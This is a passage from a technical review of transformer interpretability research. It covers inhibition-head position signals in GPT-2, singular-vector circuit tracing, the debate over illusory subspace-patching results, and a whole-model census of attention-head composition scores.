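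This result indicates that the line encodes a name's position rather than its identity. A negative multiple helped the model when "John" came first and hurt it when "Mary" came first. If the line had encoded "avoid John", the same multiple would have steered attention to "Mary" in either order. The inserted vector also came from the weights and was the same for every sentence, so it could not contain information about the names. The mover head must combine the signal with information about order already in its keys at the two names.

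Name identity still plays some part. In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which the position and identity of the repeated name pointed to different answers. The inhibition heads transmitted both kinds of information, and position had the larger effect.

The duplicate-token channel could be steered similarly. Adding a vector from head 3.0's plane at one of the names, just before the inhibition heads, changed which name the mover head avoided. The plane's two directions also separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well on long sequences of random tokens. Changing a subspace can alter behaviour through a route the model doesn't normally use, so Merullo and colleagues checked for such false positives. They concluded that the inhibition lines are a main mechanism for choosing the name.

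### When a list outgrows the channel

The inhibition heads are useful beyond the IOI task. On ordinary web text, they are most active in lists and other places where the model should avoid repeating itself. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for example, they attend to the items already named. This led Merullo and colleagues to ask what happens when the model has more than two items to distinguish.

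In the Laundry List task, one sentence names several objects to buy, and a second gives the order of purchase but stops before the last object. If the first sentence names a pencil, a cup and an apple, and the second mentions the cup and then the pencil, the answer is "apple". Shuffling the second list stops an induction head from solving the task by continuing a repeated pattern. On 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20, GPT-2 small became less accurate as the lists grew, and tended to choose the last item in the first list whether or not it was correct.

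Scaling a single inhibition part was no longer enough to steer the mover head to every item. It favoured the first or the last and skipped most of those between. The form of the attention score suggests why. If the part adds α times a fixed direction to the stream, the mover head's score for item j is roughly

aⱼ + αbⱼ,

where bⱼ depends on the item's key and aⱼ collects everything else. When α is very large, the item with the largest bⱼ wins, and when α is very negative, the one with the smallest bⱼ wins. An item in the middle can win only within a limited range of α, and may never win at all.

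Merullo and colleagues therefore varied the main parts of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together, which gave them a three-dimensional subspace. They tested a grid of points, with each coordinate running from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which item the mover head attended to most at each point. Each item had its own region. The regions for the first and last items were large, and each added item took a wedge between them. With around nine or ten items, the middle wedges became small and started to fragment.

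When the regions are small, a slight error in the inhibition heads' output can move the mover head's attention to a neighbouring item. To see how much this mattered, the researchers set the three parts by hand to a point in the region for the correct answer's position. With three items, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The mover head can therefore use a better position signal than it normally receives. But even with this signal, accuracy fell as lists grew longer, as one would expect if the subspace had too little room to keep more positions distinct.

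The intervention requires knowing the answer's position in advance, so it can diagnose the failure but can't correct it on new lists. Some errors must also have another cause, since accuracy fell short of 100% even on three-item lists. Merullo and colleagues note that the range they searched may not be the best one, so the exact breaking point is uncertain. Still, the experiment links a failure that any user could observe to a few directions in the residual stream.

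### Longer lists in larger models

Larger models handle longer lists, but they also get worse as items are added. Merullo and colleagues tested OPT and Pythia models and found that Pythia 6.9B stayed accurate up to about ten items. They did not establish whether these models use the same mechanism, and they expect capacity to increase with scale.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines a related task in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A typical prompt lists four people and what each one loves, ending with Tim and tea, and then asks what Tim loves. A model could find the answer by the pair's position in the list, by looking up the word "Tim", or by following a pointer to "tea" that it had formed earlier. To test which method the models used, the researchers copied in the last token's residual stream from another prompt, chosen so that each method would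 produce a different answer.

Position determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle of a list of 20 groups, it determined only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers, though many of the others were close to the indicated position. As the number of groups grew, the position signal became less precise, and the models compensated by relying more on the other two methods. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a simple formula combining all three methods scored 0.95 against Gemma's predicted probabilities, while exact position alone scored 0.44. Larger models thus share GPT-2's weakness with middle items but have other ways to find the answer. Because this experiment replaced the whole residual stream at one token, it does not show how many dimensions the position signal used.

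In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) measured how many dimensions individual heads in Llama 3.1-8B use to match queries and keys on a given feature. Their prompts placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. For each head, they averaged the products of query and key entries over cases where the feature matched, subtracted the average over cases where it didn't, and took the singular value decomposition of the difference. The order of the items usually took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object nine or ten. Swapping the keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved most of a head's attention to a different box, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect.

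The number of dimensions for order did not seem to depend on the number of objects. This fits the account of GPT-2 in which more items have to share a space of fixed size, although Lee and colleagues did not test for fragmentation. The method can also only find features that researchers have named in advance.

### Key composition and rotary positions

Merullo and colleagues looked for a similar channel between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, which interact through key composition, but no part of the connection stood out. The heads may still be strongly connected, since Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* found strong key-side links of this kind in GPT-2 small. The signal may need more dimensions, because the previous-token head must transmit which token it saw, while choosing between two positions takes only one number. The dimensions that Lee and colleagues measured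 for order and identity fit this explanation, but nobody has shown that it is why no channel was found.

The method also depended on knowing GPT-2 small's circuit in advance. However, a partial replication in Pythia-160M suggests that the channel is not unique to GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find an inhibition head, 6.6, and a mover head, 9.5, and found that the inhibition head affected the mover head mainly through a single part. Adding this part's matrix to the same head in earlier training checkpoints strengthened inhibition, and subtracting it weakened inhibition.

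A technical obstacle arises in most newer models, which use rotary position encoding. Instead of adding positional information to the stream, they rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The attention score becomes

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ Rᵢⱼ W_K xⱼ,

where the rotation Rᵢⱼ depends on the distance between the two tokens. There is then a different query-key matrix for every distance, and no single one to decompose. *SVD-Attention* (2026) describes this problem in Llama-2-7B, and adds that grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys, would complicate the analysis further. Value composition is unaffected, because the rotation acts only on queries and keys.

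### Tracing circuits with singular vectors

Later methods mostly decompose the query-key matrix of the head that reads. If its singular values are σₖ, with query-side directions uₖ and key-side directions vₖ, the attention score is

score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ).

If only a few terms are large, researchers can look for the earlier components that wrote along those directions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) tried this for mover head 9.9. When it compared the head's input with the full outputs of earlier heads, many heads scored highly and the known circuit was not visible. Restricting the comparison to the important singular directions made inhibition head 8.6 stand out.

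In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) made this precise by looking for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components that cause a head to attend from one token to another. If those components had not written to that subspace, the head would not have attended. Their method finds an approximate answer from one run of the model, without a second prompt for comparison. It consistently found small subspaces in the models they tested, including Gemma-2 2B. Some of these subspaces controlled attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention when a head has nothing useful to attend to.

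*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduces a refined version, ACC++. ACC++ treats each pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction as a separate candidate, ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, and removes them in that order until the weight drops below a threshold. It then repeats the procedure for each head that wrote one of the removed signals, and so on back through the model. For rotary encoding, ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors instead of the query-key matrix, so each head has only one such matrix.

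On the IOI task, this reduced the average circuit from 7,086 connections under the 2025 method to 215 in Gemma-2 2B, and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. Most signals used a single singular direction, so very low-dimensional channels also exist outside the few heads that Merullo and colleagues examined. In an automated test, a short description distinguished a signal's strongest contexts from random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test relied on a language model as judge, and a description can pass it without being complete.

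ACC++ also described the signal to head 9.9 more specifically. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final "to", and this match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the inputs to head 9.9 carry more general cues about sentence structure and have a negative cosine with the inputs when it comes second. Franco and colleagues interpret these as two mechanisms. One would also expect a negative cosine from Merullo and colleagues' line, where opposite signs suppress opposite positions, so the two accounts may partly describe the same signal.

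Earlier components can thus write different things to the same channel. A single head can also do several jobs. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) trained masks that kept or suppressed individual singular directions throughout GPT-2 small, including its MLP layers. Keeping about 9% of the directions gave 70% accuracy on IOI, compared with 79% for the full model. In mover head 9.6, one direction picked out the first token of the text, another separated names from actions, and a third responded to names more generally. Results were weaker on a number-comparison task, where the reduced model exactly matched the original's output only 33% of the time. The approach has not been tested in larger models.

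All these methods assume that singular vectors correspond to the features a head uses, but singular value decomposition always returns orthogonal directions, even if the features overlap. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies when the assumption holds, using a toy network trained to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. The network's attention head had to respond when one chosen feature appeared in the query and another in the key. After training, the head's matrix had one large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors aligned with those two features. The paper proves that this alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions. In a larger toy model with 20 important pairs, training also made the important features nearly orthogonal, so each could align with its own singular vector.

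Nobody can observe the true features in GPT-2 or Pythia directly, so Lee and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular directions align with features, a few of those directions should account for most of an attention score. Both models showed this pattern, but it doesn't prove that each direction represents a single feature. In their toy heads, separation broke down when two features together needed more dimensions than the head had. Training compressed the features into shared dimensions, and singular value decomposition no longer recovered how many dimensions each feature had.

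## Subspace patching that works for the wrong reason

When Merullo and colleagues set the position signal in GPT-2 small by hand, the mover head attended to a different name. A result like this suggests that the model itself uses the subspace, but that inference can fail. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found a direction in GPT-2 small that changes the model's answer when patched, although it seems to play no part in the model's normal computation.

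### Patching a single direction

Subspace patching copies only the part of an activation that lies in a chosen subspace. Let h_b be the activation in the run that the researcher changes (the base), and h_s the activation at the same place in another run (the source). For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

h_patched = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b) v.

The coordinate along v takes its source value, and everything orthogonal to v keeps its base value. For a larger subspace, researchers do the same along orthogonal directions that span it.

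Suppose a later component reads the activation along a vector w, and write Δ for h_s − h_b. The patch changes that reading by

(v·Δ)(v·w),

while copying the whole activation changes it by Δ·w. The first factor measures how much the two inputs differ along v. The second measures how strongly the later component responds to v. A patch has an effect only if neither is zero.

### How the illusion arises

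The two factors can come from different parts of v. Let n be a direction of length 1 that tracks the feature but affects nothing downstream, so n·w = 0. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Let m be a direction of length 1, orthogonal to n, that could change the output but has the same value on both inputs, so m·Δ = 0. They call this one dormant. Patching along n or m alone does nothing. But for v = (n + m)/√2, the change is

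(v·Δ)(v·w) = (n·Δ/√2)(m·w/√2) = ½(n·Δ)(m·w).

The difference along n determines the size of the patch, and the patch also moves the activation along m, the direction the later component responds to. If v mixes n and m with weights cos α and sin α, the factor ½ becomes cos α sin α. This is largest at 45°, so the patch has the most effect when v mixes n and m equally.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal.

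A base input of 1 has activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 has activations (5, 0, 5). Their coordinates along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 1/√2 and 5/√2. Replacing the base's coordinate with the source's adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, although the third unit still holds 1. Patching the third unit alone also gives 5, so we can't tell from the output which direction the network uses.

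Ablation can fail in the same way. Subtracting the projection onto v turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, as if v had carried the whole input.

### A direction in an MLP layer

To look for the position signal in GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. DAS learns which subspace to patch. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the patch as

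h_patched = A⁻¹[(I − D)A h_b + D A h_s],

where the learned matrix A converts the activation to new coordinates and D selects the ones to copy. If A is a rotation and D selects one coordinate, this is the one-direction patch above. Gradient descent adjusts A, with the model's weights frozen, until the patched model gives the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. DAS can find features spread over many units this way. But the training goal rewards only the effect on the output, so it can also select a sum of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

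The experiment used pairs of IOI sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. One began "Then, Mary and John" and the other "Then, John and Mary". In both, John then gave something to someone, so the correct answer is "Mary". But if a patch carries over the position signal from the other sentence, the mover heads avoid Mary's position instead of John's, and the model should answer "John".

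Makelov and colleagues measured success in two ways. The first uses the difference between the model's scores, or logits, for the correct and the repeated name. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is

FLDD = 1 − (difference after the patch) / (difference before the patch).

An FLDD of 0% means no change, 100% means the two names have equal logits, and more than 100% means the wrong name now has the higher logit. A negative value means the patch increased the logit difference in favor of the correct name. The second measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

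They trained one direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after that layer, both at the last token. Both locations lie between the inhibition heads and the mover heads. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not occur in the sentences used to train the directions.

| Patched value | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
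|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that the MLP's output matrix reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its part that the mover heads' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned MLP direction had a substantial effect. A typical sentence has a logit difference of about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the correct name. Reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Yet copying all 3,072 hidden activations, including this direction, slightly helped the correct answer.

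The MLP's output matrix maps these 3,072 activations to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space cannot affect anything downstream. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. The removed part had a length of 0.65 and the remaining part 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the derivation predicts. The removed part also separated the two name orders much better than the remaining part did.

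Another experiment gives evidence against the idea that the MLP has learned to carry position. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were the same size as the real layer's. They measured how patching along this direction changed the random MLP's output, then added that change to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than patching along the original direction did. The random weights had learned nothing about names, so the patch must have worked mainly because the layer sits between the inhibition and mover heads.

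They expect the same problem in any MLP layer that lies between two communicating components, even if the layer has no role in the task. The layer reads the signal as it passes through the residual stream, so some hidden direction tracks it. The output matrix can write in the direction that the later component reads, so some other hidden direction could imitate the signal. The problem also occurs in larger subspaces. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the same MLP gave an FLDD of 62%, which fell to 17% when they patched the read and unread parts of its directions separately.

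### Why the direction in the stream looks different

The learned direction in the residual stream passed the checks that the MLP direction failed. Its effect remained after removing the part that the three main mover heads cannot read through their queries. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most affects those heads' choice between the names, compared with about 0.04 for a random direction. Among the attention heads, only the inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the learned direction for the two name orders. The direction therefore carries a difference between the inputs even without any intervention, and we know which heads write it and which read it.

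Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion because it is a bottleneck. Anything earlier layers pass on at a token position must go through that position's stream, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP's hidden activations. They also found no subspace of the stream after layer 8 that leaves every later component unaffected. But the components that matter for a particular task could still be unaffected by some directions, so Makelov and colleagues also checked what the mover heads read.

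### Editing facts

The same geometry affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find MLP directions that could change the completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect again disappeared when they removed the unread part of each direction, and copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

They then compared such patches with ROME, Meng and colleagues' 2022 method for editing a fact by adding a rank-one matrix abᵀ to an MLP's output matrix. For a hidden activation x, the edit adds (b·x)a to the output, and a one-direction patch also adds a varying multiple of a fixed vector. In layers 20 to 35, a slightly more general intervention along one direction closely reproduced ROME's edits, but the intervention almost completely failed once they removed its unread part.

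This may explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME can work in layers that do not appear to store the fact. An edit is supposed to change the model, so using a dormant route is not a defect in itself. But a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the original fact.

### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that later components ignore, so a faithful direction can also have an unread part. In the toy network, the third unit is the obvious faithful direction. Removing its unread part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shortened vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject a direction that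 the network uses.

This objection depends on the vector's length. Wu and colleagues expected that rescaling the remainder to length 1 would make the result worse, but it restores the full change to 5. Rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, because the network's single output depends on only one direction and both remainders lie along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one. The test therefore cannot identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 dimensions and the remainder can still point in many directions.

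Wu and colleagues also regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. FLDD can be high when little has changed. If the correct name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest on the other name, FLDD is about 50% but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually share a signal in a circuit, so a component matters if patching it consistently removes half of the preference, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself. In the IOI experiment the original preference was large, so the FLDD of 46.7% reflects a substantial change in the odds.

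The criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it may not work for any other fact. The IOI experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its test used new names and a new template.

Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got similar numbers, with an interchange accuracy of about 70% in the stream and 4% in the MLP. They also found that accuracy rose across layer 8, from about 11% in the stream before it to 48% in the output of its attention heads and 69% in the stream after it. Each head in the layer gave 0% on its own, so the signal seems to depend on several heads together.

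The two groups agree on most of the IOI measurements but disagree about how to interpret them. One can also describe the MLP as containing two position signals that cancel. In the toy network, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4, exactly offsetting the rise along (1, 1, 0)/√2. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, and that rotating the toy network's hidden coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the real one. They find it unlikely that every such MLP contains strong signals that cancel almost perfectly, and the result with random weights supports their view. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure. That interpretation reasonably describes what the model could do under intervention, but it doesn't show that the model uses the direction on ordinary text.

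### Checking the inhibition channels

Merullo and colleagues applied both measures to the inhibition channels described earlier. On average, patching these subspaces between minimally different IOI sentences almost eliminated the preference for the correct name (an FLDD of 97.5%), and it changed the answer in 35% of cases (the interchange accuracy).

They compared this with a baseline of −8% and 0%, which Makelov and colleagues obtained by patching the whole MLP activation. The channels have far more effect than this component, which has little role in the task. But the comparison cannot rule out the illusion, because the illusory MLP direction also beat the baseline. A better comparison is the residual stream direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive. Patching it reached 111.5% and 45.1%, only somewhat more than the channels.

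The way Merullo and colleagues chose the channels is stronger evidence, because they selected them from the weights without searching for the largest effect on the answer. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) similarly defends its patching results by arguing that it did not choose its subspaces to maximise the effect of patching.

### The evidence a claim needs

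Before claiming that a model uses a subspace, researchers should measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of the parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

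In their two-dimensional example, the activation changes by Δ = (1, 0) and the later component reads along w = (1, 1). Patching the whole activation changes the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes it by 1.207, and patching only along the orthogonal direction changes it by −0.207. If w is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still changes the output by 0.5. The second case has the form of the illusion, and the first shows that a milder version can inflate a real effect.

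Their measurements weaken the view that the residual stream is safe. In six models with up to 1 billion parameters, they trained DAS directions at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region. At 16,489 of them, patching the direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole stream at that position. At 4,300, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole stream had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

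When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the later attention patterns, about three-quarters of the total effect at these 4,300 places disappeared. The learned directions were mostly making later heads attend to positions they would otherwise not have attended to. The stream at one position is a bottleneck only for that position, since later heads can also read from others. The training goal also contributed to the excess, which largely disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole stream at each place instead of rewarding ever larger effects.

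Even the stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger FLDD than the whole stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. The excess doesn't make the direction wrong, but it isn't additional evidence for it. A matching effect doesn't prove that a direction is right either, since the illusory direction and the whole activation in the three-unit network both change the output by 4.

Researchers therefore also need to show which components write along the direction on ordinary inputs and which read it, as Makelov and colleagues did for the inhibition and mover heads. The patched activation should also resemble natural activations. In the three-unit network, no input produces (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always 0. Grant and colleagues found shifts away from natural activations with several common methods, including DAS. Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later computation,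 but it can also activate routes the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a penalty to DAS training, and the intervention stayed just as accurate.

The search itself needs controls, such as testing on new examples and comparing with a model that has random weights. Makelov and colleagues found that DAS overfitted when they trained it on only two names. Replacing the linear map with a more flexible one makes a good score easier to get and less informative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any neural network to any algorithm.

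A patching result may also depend on the state of the rest of the model. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested this for an inhibition head and a mover head in GPT-2 small. They replaced the mover head's output and measured the effect, once with the inhibition head unchanged and once with it changed. In the median run, the two effects differed by only 2.62% of the typical effect size, and a replication on 24 new prompts also met their criteria for a small difference. They call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive. They patched whole head outputs, so the same test still has to be run on the inhibition channels themselves.

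## A census of connections in seven whole models

Wang's communication map, first released in August 2026, starts from the weights of an entire model, whereas the studies described so far started from a behaviour and looked for the subspaces behind it. Wang computed a composition score for every pair of components in which one can write something that the other later reads, whether or not anyone knows what the two do. The components are attention heads, single MLP neurons, the embedding and unembedding matrices and, in the GPT models, the matrix of position vectors that the model adds to the stream at the start.

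The map covers three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M (a similar model from the research group EleutherAI), and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small has 633 million pairs of components, nearly all of them pairs of neurons. Most of the results concern its 9,504 pairs of attention heads, and each pair has separate scores for key, query and value composition.

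### Scoring a pair against chance

Let pₖ be the share of the reader's total squared singular values that belongs to its k-th input direction, and let qₗ be the same share for the writer's l-th output direction. If θₖₗ is the angle between these two directions, the composition score C satisfies

C² = Σₖ Σₗ pₖ qₗ cos² θₖₗ.

This is the weighted average described earlier, with weights pₖqₗ that add up to 1. If we rotate the writer at random but keep its singular values, each squared cosine averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream, and so does any weighted average of them. The chance level of C² is therefore exactly 1/d for every pair, whatever its singular values. In GPT-2 small this is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

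The scatter around that level does depend on the singular values. Wang gives the exact variance, which in terms of the shares is

Var(C²) = 2 (Σₖ pₖ² − 1/d)(Σₗ qₗ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2)).

The standardised score z is (C² − 1/d) divided by the square root of this variance. If both heads spread their weight over many directions, many cosines average out and C² varies little. For two heads in GPT-2 small with 64 equal singular values each, one standard deviation is 2% of the chance level, 1/d.

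A large z can therefore go with a modest overlap. In Wang's worked example, head 4.7 writes and head 8.10 reads. This pair has a z of 15.7, and a perfectly orthogonal pair with the same singular values would have a z of −36. These values put the pair's C² at about 1.4 times the chance level. Two heads that used the same 64 dimensions with equal strength would reach 12 times the chance level. A z-score measures how clearly a pair differs from a random one, not how much signal the connection could carry.

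### Aligned and avoidant pairs

Wang calls a pair super-coupled if z is at least 2 and avoidant if z is at most −2. "Aligned" is a simpler name for the super-coupled pairs. With random weights, 2 to 3% of pairs fall into each group. In the trained models, 70 to 89% of head pairs fall into one of the two groups, averaged over the three kinds of composition. The smallest and largest models compare as follows.

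| Composition | GPT-2 small, aligned | GPT-2 small, avoidant | Pythia-6.9B, aligned | Pythia-6.9B, avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Query | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
| Value | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

In GPT-2 small, the aligned pairs have a median z between 15 and 18, depending on the kind of composition, and the avoidant pairs have a median z between −7 and −10. If the scatter is similar to that of the example pair, C² is 40 to 50% above chance for a typical aligned pair and 20 to 30% below chance for a typical avoidant pair.

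For value composition, avoidant pairs outnumber aligned pairs in all seven models. This is consistent with an ablation by Elhage and colleagues, who found value composition unimportant in their toy model, but Wang does not settle the reason for the avoidance. Some individual links are still strong, such as the duplicate-token channel in GPT-2 small.

The pattern also varies with depth. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 mostly align with heads one to three layers later, while heads in layers 7 to 11 tend to avoid one another. Heads in layer 0 avoid those in layers 1 to 7 but align strongly with those in layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding. Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position vectors, which almost all other heads avoid. This is roughly the arrangement Elhage and colleagues proposed, in which a layer's output can have little effect on some later layers and still reach others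 further on.

Each neuron reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction, so C for a pair is the absolute cosine between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. Most of GPT-2 small's 623 million neuron pairs match the random distribution, but Wang found 140,927 with an absolute cosine of 0.2 or more, where random directions would produce about 14. In 2,066 of them, it was at least 0.5. The census can't detect avoidance between neurons, because even an exactly orthogonal pair has a z of only −0.7.

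### Alignment first, avoidance later

Both departures from chance develop during training, alignment before avoidance. Pythia's developers published the model's weights at many points during its 143,000 training steps. In Pythia-160m, 61% of key-composition pairs and 73% of query-composition pairs were aligned by step 1,000, and practically none were avoidant. By step 4,000, 17% of key-composition pairs and 8% of query-composition pairs were avoidant, and by the end of training these shares were 27% and 16%. Avoidance started a little earlier in value composition, with 7% of pairs at step 1,000, and rose to 63%. Pythia-2.8B followed the same order, with no avoidant pairs at step 1,000 and 50% of value-composition pairs avoidant at the end.

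These results support only part of the claim that components use independent subspaces. Some pairs of heads overlap less than they would by chance, and this separation develops during training, as one would expect if overlap caused harmful interference. But if typical avoidant pairs still have 70 to 80% of the chance overlap, they are far from orthogonal. Chance overlap is already small in a wide stream, so interference can be low even without separate subspaces. Many other pairs overlap more than chance, which is necessary for one head to use another's output.

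Two heads can be aligned without communicating. If the writers together used every direction of the stream equally, the average C² for each reader would be exactly 1/d, and avoidant pairs would offset the aligned ones. But in key and query composition, aligned pairs are more common than avoidant ones and lie further from chance, which suggests that many heads are weighted towards the same directions. This overlap raises the scores of all the heads involved, including pairs that don't communicate.

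In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) compared all 16 pairings of the heads' query, key, value and output matrices in GPT-2 small with random subspaces. The pairing closest to random was the value matrices of earlier heads with the output matrices of later ones, which carries no signal because an earlier head can't read what a later head writes. Yet the spread of its overlaps still differed noticeably from the random prediction. Yamagiwa and colleagues therefore warn against using random subspaces as the null hypothesis in a significance test. For the same reason, the figure of 70 to 89% shows that training has organised the weights, but it isn't a count of working connections.

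### Why whole-matrix scores had looked uninformative

The census helps explain why Merullo and colleagues found whole-head scores too noisy to use in GPT-2 small. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, about 47% of head pairs are aligned, so a score above chance isn't enough to identify the few pairs in a particular circuit.

To find exceptional pairs, Wang compares each score with the scores of other pairs of the same kind that are the same number of layers apart. He uses the median and a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. With the mean and standard deviation, the strongest connections would inflate the spread, and the test would miss 61% of the selected pairs. Wang sets a threshold intended to keep false discoveries to at most 5% of the selection, and 1,051 of GPT-2 small's 28,512 head scores pass it.

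The selected connections include the key-side links from head 4.11 to the five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues had found no dominant part in one of these links when they split it into singular directions. Whole-matrix and rank-one scores can therefore each detect connections that the other misses.

Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a score for whole heads, the projection kernel, that gives every direction in a subspace equal weight. It directly compares a head's output matrix with a later head's query, key or value matrix. The score is the sum of the squared cosines between two sets of orthogonal directions, one for each subspace. For two heads in GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64, and the average for random subspaces is 64²/768, or about 5.3.

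They tested both scores by ranking GPT-2 small's head pairs and checking how near the top the known heads appeared. They had already assigned 36 of the 144 heads to classes relevant to the IOI task. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 if all the known heads come first and roughly 0.25 if the ranking is unrelated to the classes. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The kernel also did better in BLOOM-560M (0.268 against 0.141) and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct (0.251 against 0.190).

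The equal weighting may explain the kernel's advantage, since the directions in which the inhibition heads write most strongly are nearly useless to the mover head. But for value composition in GPT-2 small, the kernel reached 0.289, while another measure of similarity between the matrices reached 0.428. The test also covers only heads with a role in one task, so the composition score may capture other relationships.

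Wang's selected connections become more common with distance, joining 6.4% of head pairs one layer apart and 12.5% of those eleven layers apart. This pattern may partly reflect the choice of score. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that the composition score often gives high values to widely separated heads, while the kernel makes the flow from layer to layer easier to see.

Wang's scores for key and query composition in the Pythia models leave out the rotation from rotary position encoding, so strictly speaking they describe only a token attending to itself.

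### A community of heads that copying depends on

Wang then built a network of GPT-2 small's heads, linking two heads if at least one of their three scores passed the threshold. A standard algorithm for dividing a network into densely linked groups found five communities of 19 to 38 heads. One community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads and two of the three main mover heads from the IOI circuit. These seven heads stayed together in all ten runs with different random seeds, although the algorithm had no information about what any head does.

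To test whether this community affects behaviour, Wang measured induction as earlier studies had, using a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The copying gain, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, is 12.4 nats in GPT-2 small. Wang ablated groups of heads by fixing their attention-weighted values at their average, and for comparison did the same to five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

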